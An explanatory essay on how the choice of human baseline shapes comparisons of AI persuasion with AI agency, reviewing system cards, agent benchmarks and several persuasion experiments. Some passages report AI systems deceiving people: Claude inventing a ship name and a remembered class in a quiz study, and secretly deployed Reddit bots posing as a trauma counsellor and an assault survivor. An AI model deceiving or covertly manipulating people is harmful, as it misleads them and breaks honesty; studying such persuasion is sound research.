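# Human baselines in comparisons of AI persuasion and AI agency

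## The comparison and the four ways its human baselines differ

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Researchers often judge how capable a model is by comparing it with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people. Saying that a model is "better than humans" means little unless the reader knows which people were measured and what they were doing.

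Studies of AI persuasion and tests of AI agency have given results that seem to conflict. In persuasion studies, a model tries to change what a person thinks, and models have often done as well as people or better. In agency tests, researchers give a model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and leave it to carry out a task of many steps by itself. Until 2025, these AI agents usually failed at tasks that take a skilled professional a full working day. But the persuasion studies mostly compared models with ordinary people in short exchanges, while the agency tests compared them with skilled professionals on work lasting hours or days. Some of the gap between persuasion and agency may therefore come from the different human baselines rather than from the models.

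### The two claims

The comparison combines the claim that language models persuade at least as well as people do with the claim that the same models are unreliable agents. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an early forecast of a similar gap. On 25 October 2023 he wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have very strange results. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it for Fox News the following week. Altman did not define "superhuman". General intelligence is also broader than agency, so the forecast does not strictly predict that persuasive models will be poor agents, though weak results in agent tests would fit it. In October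 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover.

By 2024 OpenAI was publishing both findings about a single model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, rated GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for autonomy. Taken together, the model's articles and conversations changed political opinions no more than professional writers' articles did, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100 trials on tasks that tested whether it could acquire resources and copy itself to other machines.

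The contrast is sharper in OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* of January 2025. For persuasion, OpenAI took posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Human graders saw a post with either a persuasive reply from a forum member or a reply from a model, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 such ratings to calculate how often a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one. The figure for o3-mini was roughly 80 to 90 percent, which OpenAI interpreted as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It reserved "superhuman" for results far above the 95th percentile.

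For agency, OpenAI tested whether o3-mini could reproduce pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) made by OpenAI employees. The model edited the code with command-line tools, and a run counted as a success only if it passed every hidden test. The model scored 0 percent.

The persuasion score compares o3-mini with members of a public forum, while the agency score compares it with OpenAI's engineers. Because every agency task came from a change that an employee had already made, the human success rate is 100 percent by construction. The model's score of zero is also a poor measure of its engineering skill, since OpenAI suspected that it had misunderstood the format for using its tools. It kept calling a tool that did not exist. OpenAI's overall risk rating for o3-mini was "medium" for both persuasion and autonomy, so even in January 2025 the contrast appeared in these scores but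 not in the overall ratings.

Both claims depend on when the models were tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more persuasive than expert persuaders as well as ordinary people. Agents have improved greatly since OpenAI published those scores. The software tasks that a leading model completes about half the time went from those that take an expert about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3 (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*), to those that take about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that rapid improvement was continuing and that the abilities were becoming harder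 to measure.

### How the two kinds of test work

A persuasion experiment involves a persuader, the person or AI trying to change a view, and a persuadee, the person whose view the researchers measure. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows the procedure. Each persuadee rated their agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation, and then rated the statement again. A web application assigned persuadees at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation, in which a chatbot discussed some neutral topic. The control group is necessary because ratings can move for reasons unconnected with persuasion. People may simply answer a little differently the second time. The persuasive effect is what remains once the researchers have allowed for this:

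*persuasive effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement after the control conversation*

with a statistical adjustment for where each person started. If two groups start level, and agreement ends at 58 among those who met a persuader and at 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 percentage points. There is no right answer and no pass mark. The researchers calculate one effect for the AI and another for the human persuaders, and the human effect is the baseline.

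An agent test starts with a task whose outcome someone can check. In one task that Kwa and colleagues used, the agent has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. This takes a human professional 56 minutes. In another, which takes a professional eight hours, it has to make a piece of financial software run thirty times faster. The researchers place the model in a computing environment with a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The model works until it finishes or uses up its allowance, and a program then grades what it has produced. Some tasks give a pass or fail, but for those that give a score, the researchers choose a pass mark that represents human performance. Kwa and colleagues ran each task about eight times, and the agent's success rate is the share of runs that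 pass.

Such a rule gives no credit for partial progress. GPT-4o scored zero in trials where it completed many of the substeps, such as creating login keys and connecting to remote machines. In a few runs it passed the automatic grader, but OpenAI's staff read the record and found that it had, for instance, started a web server but ignored the requirement that the server draw its answers from a particular model.

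### Four differences between the baselines

The human baselines in tests of AI persuasion and AI agency differ in who the humans are, how long the task is, what counts toward the score, and what conditions the people and the AI work under.

Persuasion studies have mostly recruited laypeople, who have no special skill in the task, through websites that pay for short online jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs many of Kwa's co-authors, pays people called baseliners to attempt the tasks in its agent tests, and records their time and success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use people with even more expertise. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in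 designing experiments, recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

The choice of participants can change a human baseline substantially even when the task stays the same. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text was singular or plural. Crowd workers who were native speakers of English got 69.0 percent right, while local students who spoke English as a second language got 80.8 percent. A model with 75 percent accuracy would therefore exceed the crowd workers' baseline but not the students'. Another group of crowd workers, who had declared themselves experts in the English language, scored 68.5 percent, no better than the other crowd workers. The paper attributes this to the recruitment site not making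 clear what kind of expertise it meant. Calling a baseline "expert" is not very informative without evidence of the participants' skill.

The two kinds of test also differ clearly in length. The conversations in Hackenburg's experiments on political attitudes lasted a median of 14 minutes. The tasks that Kwa and colleagues assembled run from one second to 30 hours of human work, and models succeed less often as the tasks get longer. This is partly because longer tasks give an agent more chances to make an error. An agent that got each step right 99 percent of the time, and could never recover from an error, would finish a task of 100 steps only about 37 percent of the time. Real agents recover from some errors, and Kwa and colleagues list a better ability to adapt to mistakes among the causes of recent progress. Errors accumulate much less in a short persuasive chat, where one weak message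 need not spoil the result. The o3-mini results show a similar pattern within a single field. The model solved 92 percent of the coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews, which OpenAI describes as tasks of about an hour, and none of the pull requests. OpenAI warned that success on such short problems does not necessarily carry over to research work that takes a month or more. Length does not fully explain the zero on pull requests, though, because the trouble with tool formats also contributed.

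A scoring rule turns a performance, whether human or AI, into a number. An average shift in opinion gives credit for every point of movement, so a persuader who moves most people slightly can score respectably without winning anyone over. In the ChangeMyView test, graders rated how persuasive a reply looked, and nobody recorded whether the original poster changed their mind. A pass mark gives no credit for work that is nearly right. Researchers also have to decide which human score to report. Persuasion experiments generally report a group average, while *TasteVal* takes the best human attempt at each task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets the human score at 100 percent for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, on the grounds that people routinely do such tasks. That is the hardest possible human baseline to match, and no person had to achieve it.

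The last difference is in working conditions, where neither kind of test is clearly fairer. METR generally gives its baseliners the same instructions and tools as the agents, but it notes that both start with little context. Its baseliners are like a contractor in the first week, and probably take longer than a professional who already knows the project. In persuasion experiments, the AI and the human persuader use the same chat window, but the AI can write far more, far faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that people who sign up for a study have volunteered their attention, which persuaders elsewhere must first get.

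Test conditions can also hide a skill. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell borrows a distinction from developmental psychology between competence, the capacity a test is meant to reveal, and performance, what the subject does under the demands of that test. An infant may know that a hidden toy still exists but be unable to coordinate the movements needed to reach it. If OpenAI's suspicion about tool formats is right, o3-mini's score of zero was at least partly a failure of performance in this sense.

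By late 2026, some human baselines also came from people who could use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, allowed its human participants to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *TasteVal* let its participants use an AI to write code, but not to help them design experiments or interpret the results. Comparisons with people who work this way are closer to current professional practice, but they do not measure what people can do alone, so their results are not directly comparable with those of older tests.

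### An invented example

Suppose that an AI is more persuasive than 60 percent of adults and also better than 60 percent of adults at carrying out long tasks unaided. One research team compares its persuasion with that of the median adult and reports that the AI is "better than humans". Another team compares its agency with that of the top 5 percent of adults and reports that the AI is "below human level". Someone who reads both reports may conclude that AI is good at persuasion and bad at agency, but the contrast comes entirely from the choice of baseline and would reverse if the teams swapped baselines.

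Any AI above the 50th percentile in persuasion and below the 95th in agency would receive the same two reports. That includes an AI at the 55th percentile in persuasion and the 90th in agency, which is a much better agent than persuader. The two reports therefore cannot show which skill is stronger, let alone by how much.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a procedure that would remove this confusion. The AI and a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would get the same tasks, instructions, answer format and access to tools. Researchers would then report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms. For skills that most adults have to some degree, such as persuasion, this seems clearly better than reporting only that the AI won or lost.

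A representative sample of adults is less useful for the tasks in agent tests. Few adults can write code for a graphics processor, so an agent that could do it at all would rank near the top of the sample, even if no company would hire it. This gives agent researchers a good reason to use professionals. The median adult is a sensible baseline for judging whether a chatbot is more convincing than an ordinary acquaintance, as an engineer is for judging whether an agent could do an engineer's job. But it is a mistake to compare the two results as if they were on a common scale.

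The example also covers only one of the four differences, the choice of people. Percentiles cannot correct as easily for the other three. Even if the same thousand adults attempted both a 14-minute chat and an eight-hour programming task, the two would still test different skills.

### What a sound human baseline requires

Weak human baselines are common across AI research. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) audited 115 published baselines using a checklist of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting them, which they drew from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. By their standard, the method must be rigorous enough to measure a difference between human and AI performance reliably, and the documentation must be full enough for others to assess that difference. They concluded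 that existing practice falls short on both counts, although developers and researchers often rely on it to describe models as "super-human".

The plain-language summary of *Position* says more bluntly that most of the comparisons are not very trustworthy. It gives two faults as examples. Many studies compare the AI with too few people, and in others the people and the AI do different tasks that the study presents as the same.

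*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, describes what good documentation would contain. It requires a developer to state how many people took part in the human test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. The developer must also describe the test's conditions, including what resources the participants could use, and disclose any differences from the AI's test. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or unfeasible. These items cover most of what a reader would need to spot differences in people and conditions, and a persuasion study or an agent benchmark could adopt them without much change.

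The two faults affect persuasion studies and agent tests unequally. Small numbers are mainly a problem for agent tests, because a day of a skilled professional's time costs far more than fifteen minutes of a crowd worker's. Hackenburg and colleagues had 295 human persuaders, while *AppSci-Bench* had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours. *AppSci-Bench* notes that agent benchmarks rarely include any non-AI baseline. Its agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, but neither the people nor the agent were consistently ahead. With only two people per task, a different pair could well have produced a different ranking.

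## Chatbots against online crowd workers

Persuasion research has the large samples that agent benchmarks lack. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, into one estimate that gives more weight to the more precise studies. All seven compared a language model's persuasiveness directly with people's, and all recruited participants through online panels such as Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. These studies should show whether persuasion research relies on laypeople and brief messages.

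### Who the human persuaders were

For each study, Hölbling and colleagues recorded the model, the format, the topic and the outcome. They did not record who the human persuaders were, what they earned or how long they had, but two of the studies report these details. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used short written debates, and *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz. An earlier version of the quiz paper had a different title and listed Philipp Schoenegger first, so other work often cites it as Schoenegger and colleagues.

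In the table, a dash marks a detail that the meta-analysis leaves out.

| Study and AI model | Format | Human persuaders | Their pay and time | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Live chat during a quiz | Crowd workers | £5 for about half an hour, plus a reward for success | Whether the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer |
| Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 | Live debate on a social or political issue | Crowd workers | Flat $3.15 for about 16 minutes | Agreement, on a 5-point scale |
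| Political conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Live chat | – | – | Change in attitude, on a 5-point scale |
| Health stories, GPT-4 | One text of 200 to 500 words | – | – | Support for a policy, or intention to act |
| Propaganda, GPT-3 | One text under 200 words | – | – | Agreement, on a 5-point scale |
| Pro-vaccination messages, GPT-3 | One text under 200 words | A public health authority | – | How effective readers thought the message was |
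| Policy messages, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | One text under 200 words | – | – | Support for a policy, on a 101-point scale |

The studies were brief. Four of the seven used a single text of no more than 500 words, and the debates lasted ten minutes. The evidence that the studies used laypeople is less complete. The persuadees came from online panels in every study, but the persuaders were crowd workers in only two of the three studies where their identity is clear. In the third, as Liu and colleagues point out, readers rated GPT-3's messages as more effective than those from a public health authority. That is a professional baseline of a sort, though the readers only rated the messages, as in OpenAI's ChangeMyView test.

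### A pooled difference of almost zero

The seven studies used different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues converted each result into a standard unit called Hedges' *g*:

*g = (average result with the AI − average result with human persuaders) ÷ standard deviation*

with a small correction for sample size. The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. A positive *g* means that the AI was more persuasive.

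On average, the models and the people were about equally persuasive. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.02 would be half a point.

Results varied a lot between the studies behind this average. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was about 76 percent. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the format (a single text or a conversation) and the topic explained the variation. None of these made a significant difference alone. A statistical model that included all three explained about 82 percent of the variation between studies and reduced I² to about 36 percent. In that model, AI did better relative to people in conversations than in single texts, and better on health than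 on politics.

Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined model may overfit, meaning it may describe these particular studies without revealing any general pattern. Their table of studies strongly supports this warning, because each of the seven has a different combination of language model, format and topic. With six adjustable numbers, the combined model can nearly fit each study separately. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than its successor GPT-4 when format and topic are held equal, which is hard to believe.

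The missing information about the human persuaders makes these factors even harder to interpret. Each effect size measures the gap between AI and human persuaders, so weaker human persuaders widen it just as a better model does. In the combined model, GPT-4 appears more persuasive than Claude. But GPT-4's only conversations were in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, where the human persuaders got no reward for winning, while one of the three Claude results came from a study that rewarded its human persuaders for success. Some of GPT-4's apparent advantage could therefore come from differences between the human persuaders.

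The pooled result is now mainly of historical interest because almost all the models in it date from before 2025. It also doesn't measure how AI compares with skilled persuaders. Other experiments have tested this directly, including one that compared GPT-4 with consultants and the later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used selected and expert persuaders.

### GPT-4 in live debates

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 American adults through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant debated an opponent in writing. The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 3 design, meaning that it varied three things at once:

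- The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant.
- The opponent either did or did not see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
- The topic was one on which people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions.

This makes 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. The website then assigned them a side at random. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again. Salvi and colleagues counted participants as persuaded if their second rating moved toward the opponent's side.

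GPT-4 did best when it had the personal information. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81.2 percent higher than in ordinary debates between two people, with a confidence interval from 26.0 to 160.7 percent. The paper's best-known figure, that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 percent of the time, comes from converting odds of 1.812 to 1 into a probability (1.812 ÷ 2.812). It leaves out ties, where the two were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale.

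Without the personal information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 percent higher than a person's, but the confidence interval ran from −16.2 to 77.3 percent, so the difference was not statistically significant. People who received personal information about their opponents did no better than people without it, but they had no extra time to read it or work out how to use it.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal information than without it (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4's advantage over human opponents still stands, but the experiment no longer gives firm evidence that personal information caused it.

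The human opponents had very little at stake. Salvi and colleagues told them to be as persuasive as possible, but paid everyone $3.15, or about $11.80 an hour, whatever the outcome. Each person could take part in only one debate, so nobody could learn from a first attempt. Many also had to defend a view they did not hold. This seems to matter less than one might expect, because GPT-4 with personal information was still ahead in debates where the opponent's assigned side matched their earlier opinion, though the sample was small and the estimate very imprecise.

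The debate format may have weakened the human baseline further. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, including those with human persuaders, participants tended to move away from their opponent's position and toward the side they were defending. Salvi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people's opinions can harden when they express them. Canvassers and salespeople don't usually begin by asking the other person to write a case against them, so the same crowd workers might have done better in an ordinary conversation.

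GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and the people wrote longer texts, so it did not win by writing more. This makes the result more impressive than those of experiments in which the AI can write much more than its opponent. The paper suggests repeating the comparison with competitive debaters and people who work in political campaigns or public communication.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

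Liu and colleagues argue that unmotivated human participants can make an AI look better than it is, so they rewarded people for persuading successfully.

Their first experiment had 1,242 Prolific participants. The researchers randomly chose 354 to be persuaders and 888 to take a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the software told the persuader whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers with a partner knew that the partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not give helpful advice.

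Some of the arguments were made up. One human persuader, who had to convince a quiz taker that Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle*, said it was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude, given the same task, wrote that the ship was the *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a class on the history of science.

The basic payment was £5, or about £10 an hour. Persuaders had a financial incentive to get quiz takers to choose the assigned answer, and quiz takers had a financial incentive to answer correctly. Of the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader, the 50 most accurate (about one in 14) won a £10 bonus. Messages from participants suggested that they considered £10 a significant sum, but it is far less than a lawyer or a professional fundraiser can gain by being convincing.

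The main measure was compliance, the percentage of responses that matched the answer the persuader argued for. Accuracy was the percentage of correct responses. Quiz takers who worked alone were 70.2 percent accurate.

| Persuader's aim | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with a person | Claude's lead | Accuracy with Claude | Accuracy with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: steer toward the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points | 82.4% | 78.0% |
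| Deceptive: steer toward the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Claude was better at both tasks, but its lead was about three times as large in deception as in truthful persuasion. Part of the reason may be that many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway, so even a perfect truthful persuader could not have improved their results much. When Liu and colleagues removed 12 questions that more than 90 percent of people got right alone, Claude's lead in truthful persuasion was no longer statistically significant, but its lead in deception remained at nearly ten points. Claude's deception also lowered quiz takers' accuracy more, by 15.1 points compared with working alone, while deception by a person lowered it by 7.8.

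A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3 but included no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared the model with the human persuaders from the first experiment. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans in deception but not in truthful persuasion. On the question types used in both experiments, quiz takers went along with DeepSeek's deception in 34.7 percent of their answers, compared with 28.2 percent for the human persuaders and 40.0 percent for Claude. This comparison is weaker than the one between Claude and humans because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

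The models' advantage also shrank during the quiz. Compliance was about 13 points higher with Claude than with a person on the first question, and the gap narrowed by about one point per question, which would leave roughly four points by the tenth. Compliance with human persuaders hardly changed. This suggests that a short test can overstate how persuasive an AI would be over a longer relationship. But the quiz was unusual because persuaders argued for a wrong answer about half the time, which gave quiz takers repeated chances to catch them. Compliance with the AI fell when it was deceptive and held steady when it was truthful. Quiz takers who had already resisted a deceptive AI were also less likely to comply later, which did not happen with human persuaders. An AI that argued only for true claims, or whose claims were harder to check, might keep its advantage for much longer.

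Liu and colleagues suggest that confident language explains part of Claude's success. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more often than the human persuaders, who used more hedges, such as "maybe". Claude's messages were also longer, but length alone did not explain its advantage when the analysis considered other features of the writing.

The paper argues that beating people who have an incentive would show a robust ability rather than a weak comparison group, which is only partly right. A reward gives people a reason to try, so Claude's lead makes it less likely that AI beats crowd workers merely because they are bored. But the researchers assigned the role of persuader at random, so the persuaders were ordinary participants with no particular skill in changing minds, and a £10 bonus cannot give them that skill.

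### Two percentiles for GPT-4o

A percentile ranks a performance within a group, so it depends on who is in the group. Two tests of GPT-4o used the same forum, r/ChangeMyView, but produced very different percentiles.

The first was OpenAI's own and used the method it later applied to o3-mini. OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024 put GPT-4o at the 78th percentile and the older GPT-3.5 at the 50th. The human baseline consisted of replies that OpenAI described as persuasive, so it was probably stronger than the average reply on the forum. The result also depended on the model version, and the *o1 system card* of December 2024 placed a newer version of GPT-4o between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

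The second test took place on the forum itself. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reports that a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 to see whether they changed people's minds. According to Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), the model was GPT-4o and reached the 98th percentile of real users. The moderators objected that the team had experimented on people without their consent. The university gave the principal investigator a warning but stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

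Linch treats the difference as a sign that laboratory tests may understate what AI can do. That is possible, but a change of reference group alone could produce a similar difference. In a forum with 100 members, for example, ninety might change someone's mind with 2 percent of their replies, eight with 8 percent and two with 20 percent. A bot that succeeds with 15 percent of its replies would do better than 98 members, which puts it at the 98th percentile. Compared with only the ten most persuasive members, the same bot with the same success rate would do better than eight, which puts it at the 80th.

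The two tests differed in other ways too. OpenAI's evaluators only rated replies, while the Zurich team tried to change the original posters' views. The Zurich bots could also lie about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that they had posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others. Researchers also reviewed the bots' replies before posting them. Because of these differences, the 20-point gap cannot show how much the reference group mattered in practice.

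Neither percentile measures GPT-4o against professional persuaders. Members of r/ChangeMyView may well be better at arguing with strangers than the average crowd worker, since they choose to do it, but for most of them it is a hobby.

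## One persuasion experiment with five classes of human persuader

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with five classes of human persuader, from randomly chosen crowd workers to world champion debaters. They released the paper in June 2026 and later retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The task and the scoring rule stayed almost the same across the five classes, so the results come close to directly measuring how much the choice of people affects comparisons of AI and human persuasion.

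### Four experiments on one platform

The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. The first compared AI with random laypeople, laypeople who had done well in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters. In the second, the debaters returned after coaching, and the team also tested an AI limited to writing as briefly and slowly as a person. The third added professional canvassers, whose job is to persuade members of the public in conversation. In the fourth, canvassers and an AI tried to raise money for Save the Children.

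All four used the same web platform, which opened for four hours at a time so that persuadees, human persuaders and models were available together. The software did not show persuadees whether their partner was a person. The partners took strict turns, up to ten, and the persuadee could leave after the second. GPT-4o was the partner in the control conversations.

The first three experiments used ten statements about UK policy, each of which included a drawback. One was in favour of the monarchy, even though it costs the public money and nobody elects the monarch. Persuadees could take part up to five times, with a different statement each time.

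To estimate the effects, the team fitted a statistical model in which a persuadee's final agreement depends on several things at once:

*final agreement = starting agreement + issue + type of partner + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual persuadee*

The weight on the term for the type of partner gives the persuasive effect. The last two terms allow for people who are unusually persuasive or unusually easy to persuade. Without them, the analysis would treat the 975 conversations held by 19 canvassers as independent evidence about canvassers, and the confidence intervals could be too narrow.

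The experiment used six AI models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team also prepared the models by instructing them to concentrate on giving information, which earlier research had found to be the best strategy for changing attitudes.

### Pay, preparation and selection

The five classes differed in much more than talent.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Rewards for persuading | Preparation |
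|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | About £8 a conversation; top prizes of £250 to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Top prizes of £250 to £1,000 | 7 days' notice |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About £8.50 a conversation; top prizes of £250 to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice |
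| Coached debaters | 43 of the 56 | £30 | About £10 a conversation; top prizes of £250 to £1,000 | In total, about 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice |

The random laypeople were Prolific workers chosen to be representative of the UK. Their pay followed the protocol of the earlier quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this group links the experiment to the earlier studies.

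The team chose the selected laypeople through a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations on the same platform. The team invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, where each conversation earned them a bonus of £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to AI's, so someone half as persuasive as AI would get £7.50.

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions, and they had competed for almost nine years on average. They voted on which policy statements they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other human persuaders had to use the same statements. The canvassers came from a UK firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did any preparation in their own time.

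The debaters earned an average of £159 each in conversation bonuses alone, and £267 after coaching. Bonuses this large make lack of effort an implausible explanation for AI's lead, whereas it was plausible in the GPT-4 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which paid debaters a flat rate.

### The part of AI's lead that depends on the baseline

AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader. The table gives each class's persuasive effect and AI's lead over it, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

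| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Replacing random laypeople with elite debaters takes 3.6 points off AI's lead. As a share of the original lead, that is

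*(8.2 − 4.6) ÷ 8.2 = 0.44*

or about 44 percent. Put another way, if the team had tested only crowd workers, a little under half of the lead it reported would have come from using crowd workers rather than debaters. Slightly more than half would have remained against much stronger opponents. The same calculation gives 32 percent for selected laypeople and 28 percent for canvassers.

The 44 percent is only a rough estimate, partly because both leads are uncertain. If the true leads were at opposite ends of their confidence intervals, the share could be as low as 9 percent (with leads of 6.7 and 6.1 points) or as high as 68 percent (with leads of 9.7 and 3.1 points). Errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely, so a proper confidence interval would be narrower, but a true share of 30 or 55 percent would not be surprising.

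The share also depends on the analysis. The first four leads in the table come from a calculation that pools three experiments and implies an effect of about 12.9 points for AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the first two experiments separately, AI's effect was 13.9 points and its lead over uncoached debaters was 6.0 points. The lead over coached debaters comes from this second analysis. If debaters were still 3.6 points more persuasive than laypeople in that analysis, AI's lead over laypeople would be 9.6 points and the share would be about 38 percent.

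A stronger model would reduce the share further, even if the people were no less persuasive. If AI's effect rose by five points, its lead over laypeople would be 13.2 points, and the debaters' 3.6-point lead would be 27 percent of that. If the AI were only as persuasive as the debaters, the share would be 100 percent. The share therefore applies only to the models in these experiments.

The 3.6-point gap between debaters and random laypeople also combines everything that separated the two groups, including pay, practice, research and the choice of issues. Selected laypeople had no background in debating, yet they closed 2.5 points of that gap and did about as well as the professional canvassers. This suggests that a crowd-worker baseline is weak largely because studies don't select their participants and give them little reason or time to improve. Researchers could fix much of that without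 hiring professionals.

The AI's lead over human persuaders depended at least as much on who was being persuaded as on who the human persuaders were. Among people initially fairly opposed to the statement (at the 25th percentile of agreement), AI led by 8.7 points. Among people who already leaned toward it (at the 75th percentile), AI led by 3.7 points. Some of this difference is probably a ceiling effect, since people who already agree have less room to move. Across the ten policy statements, the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. A study could therefore change its result as much by choosing different topics or persuadees as by replacing crowd workers with champions.

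### How little human persuaders differed

Class averages could hide a few exceptional people, so the team estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because each coached debater had one from before coaching and one from after. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI.

This is weaker evidence than 318 separate defeats would be. A random layperson held only about eight conversations, so one very stubborn persuadee could sharply lower their average. The team therefore adjusted each person's result toward the average for their class, with a larger adjustment when there was less data. A layperson who beat AI's average over eight conversations would probably not stand out after this adjustment, whether the success was luck or real skill. As a check, the team repeated the analysis without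 the adjustment, and three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's at the 5 percent level. If every persuader had been as good as AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

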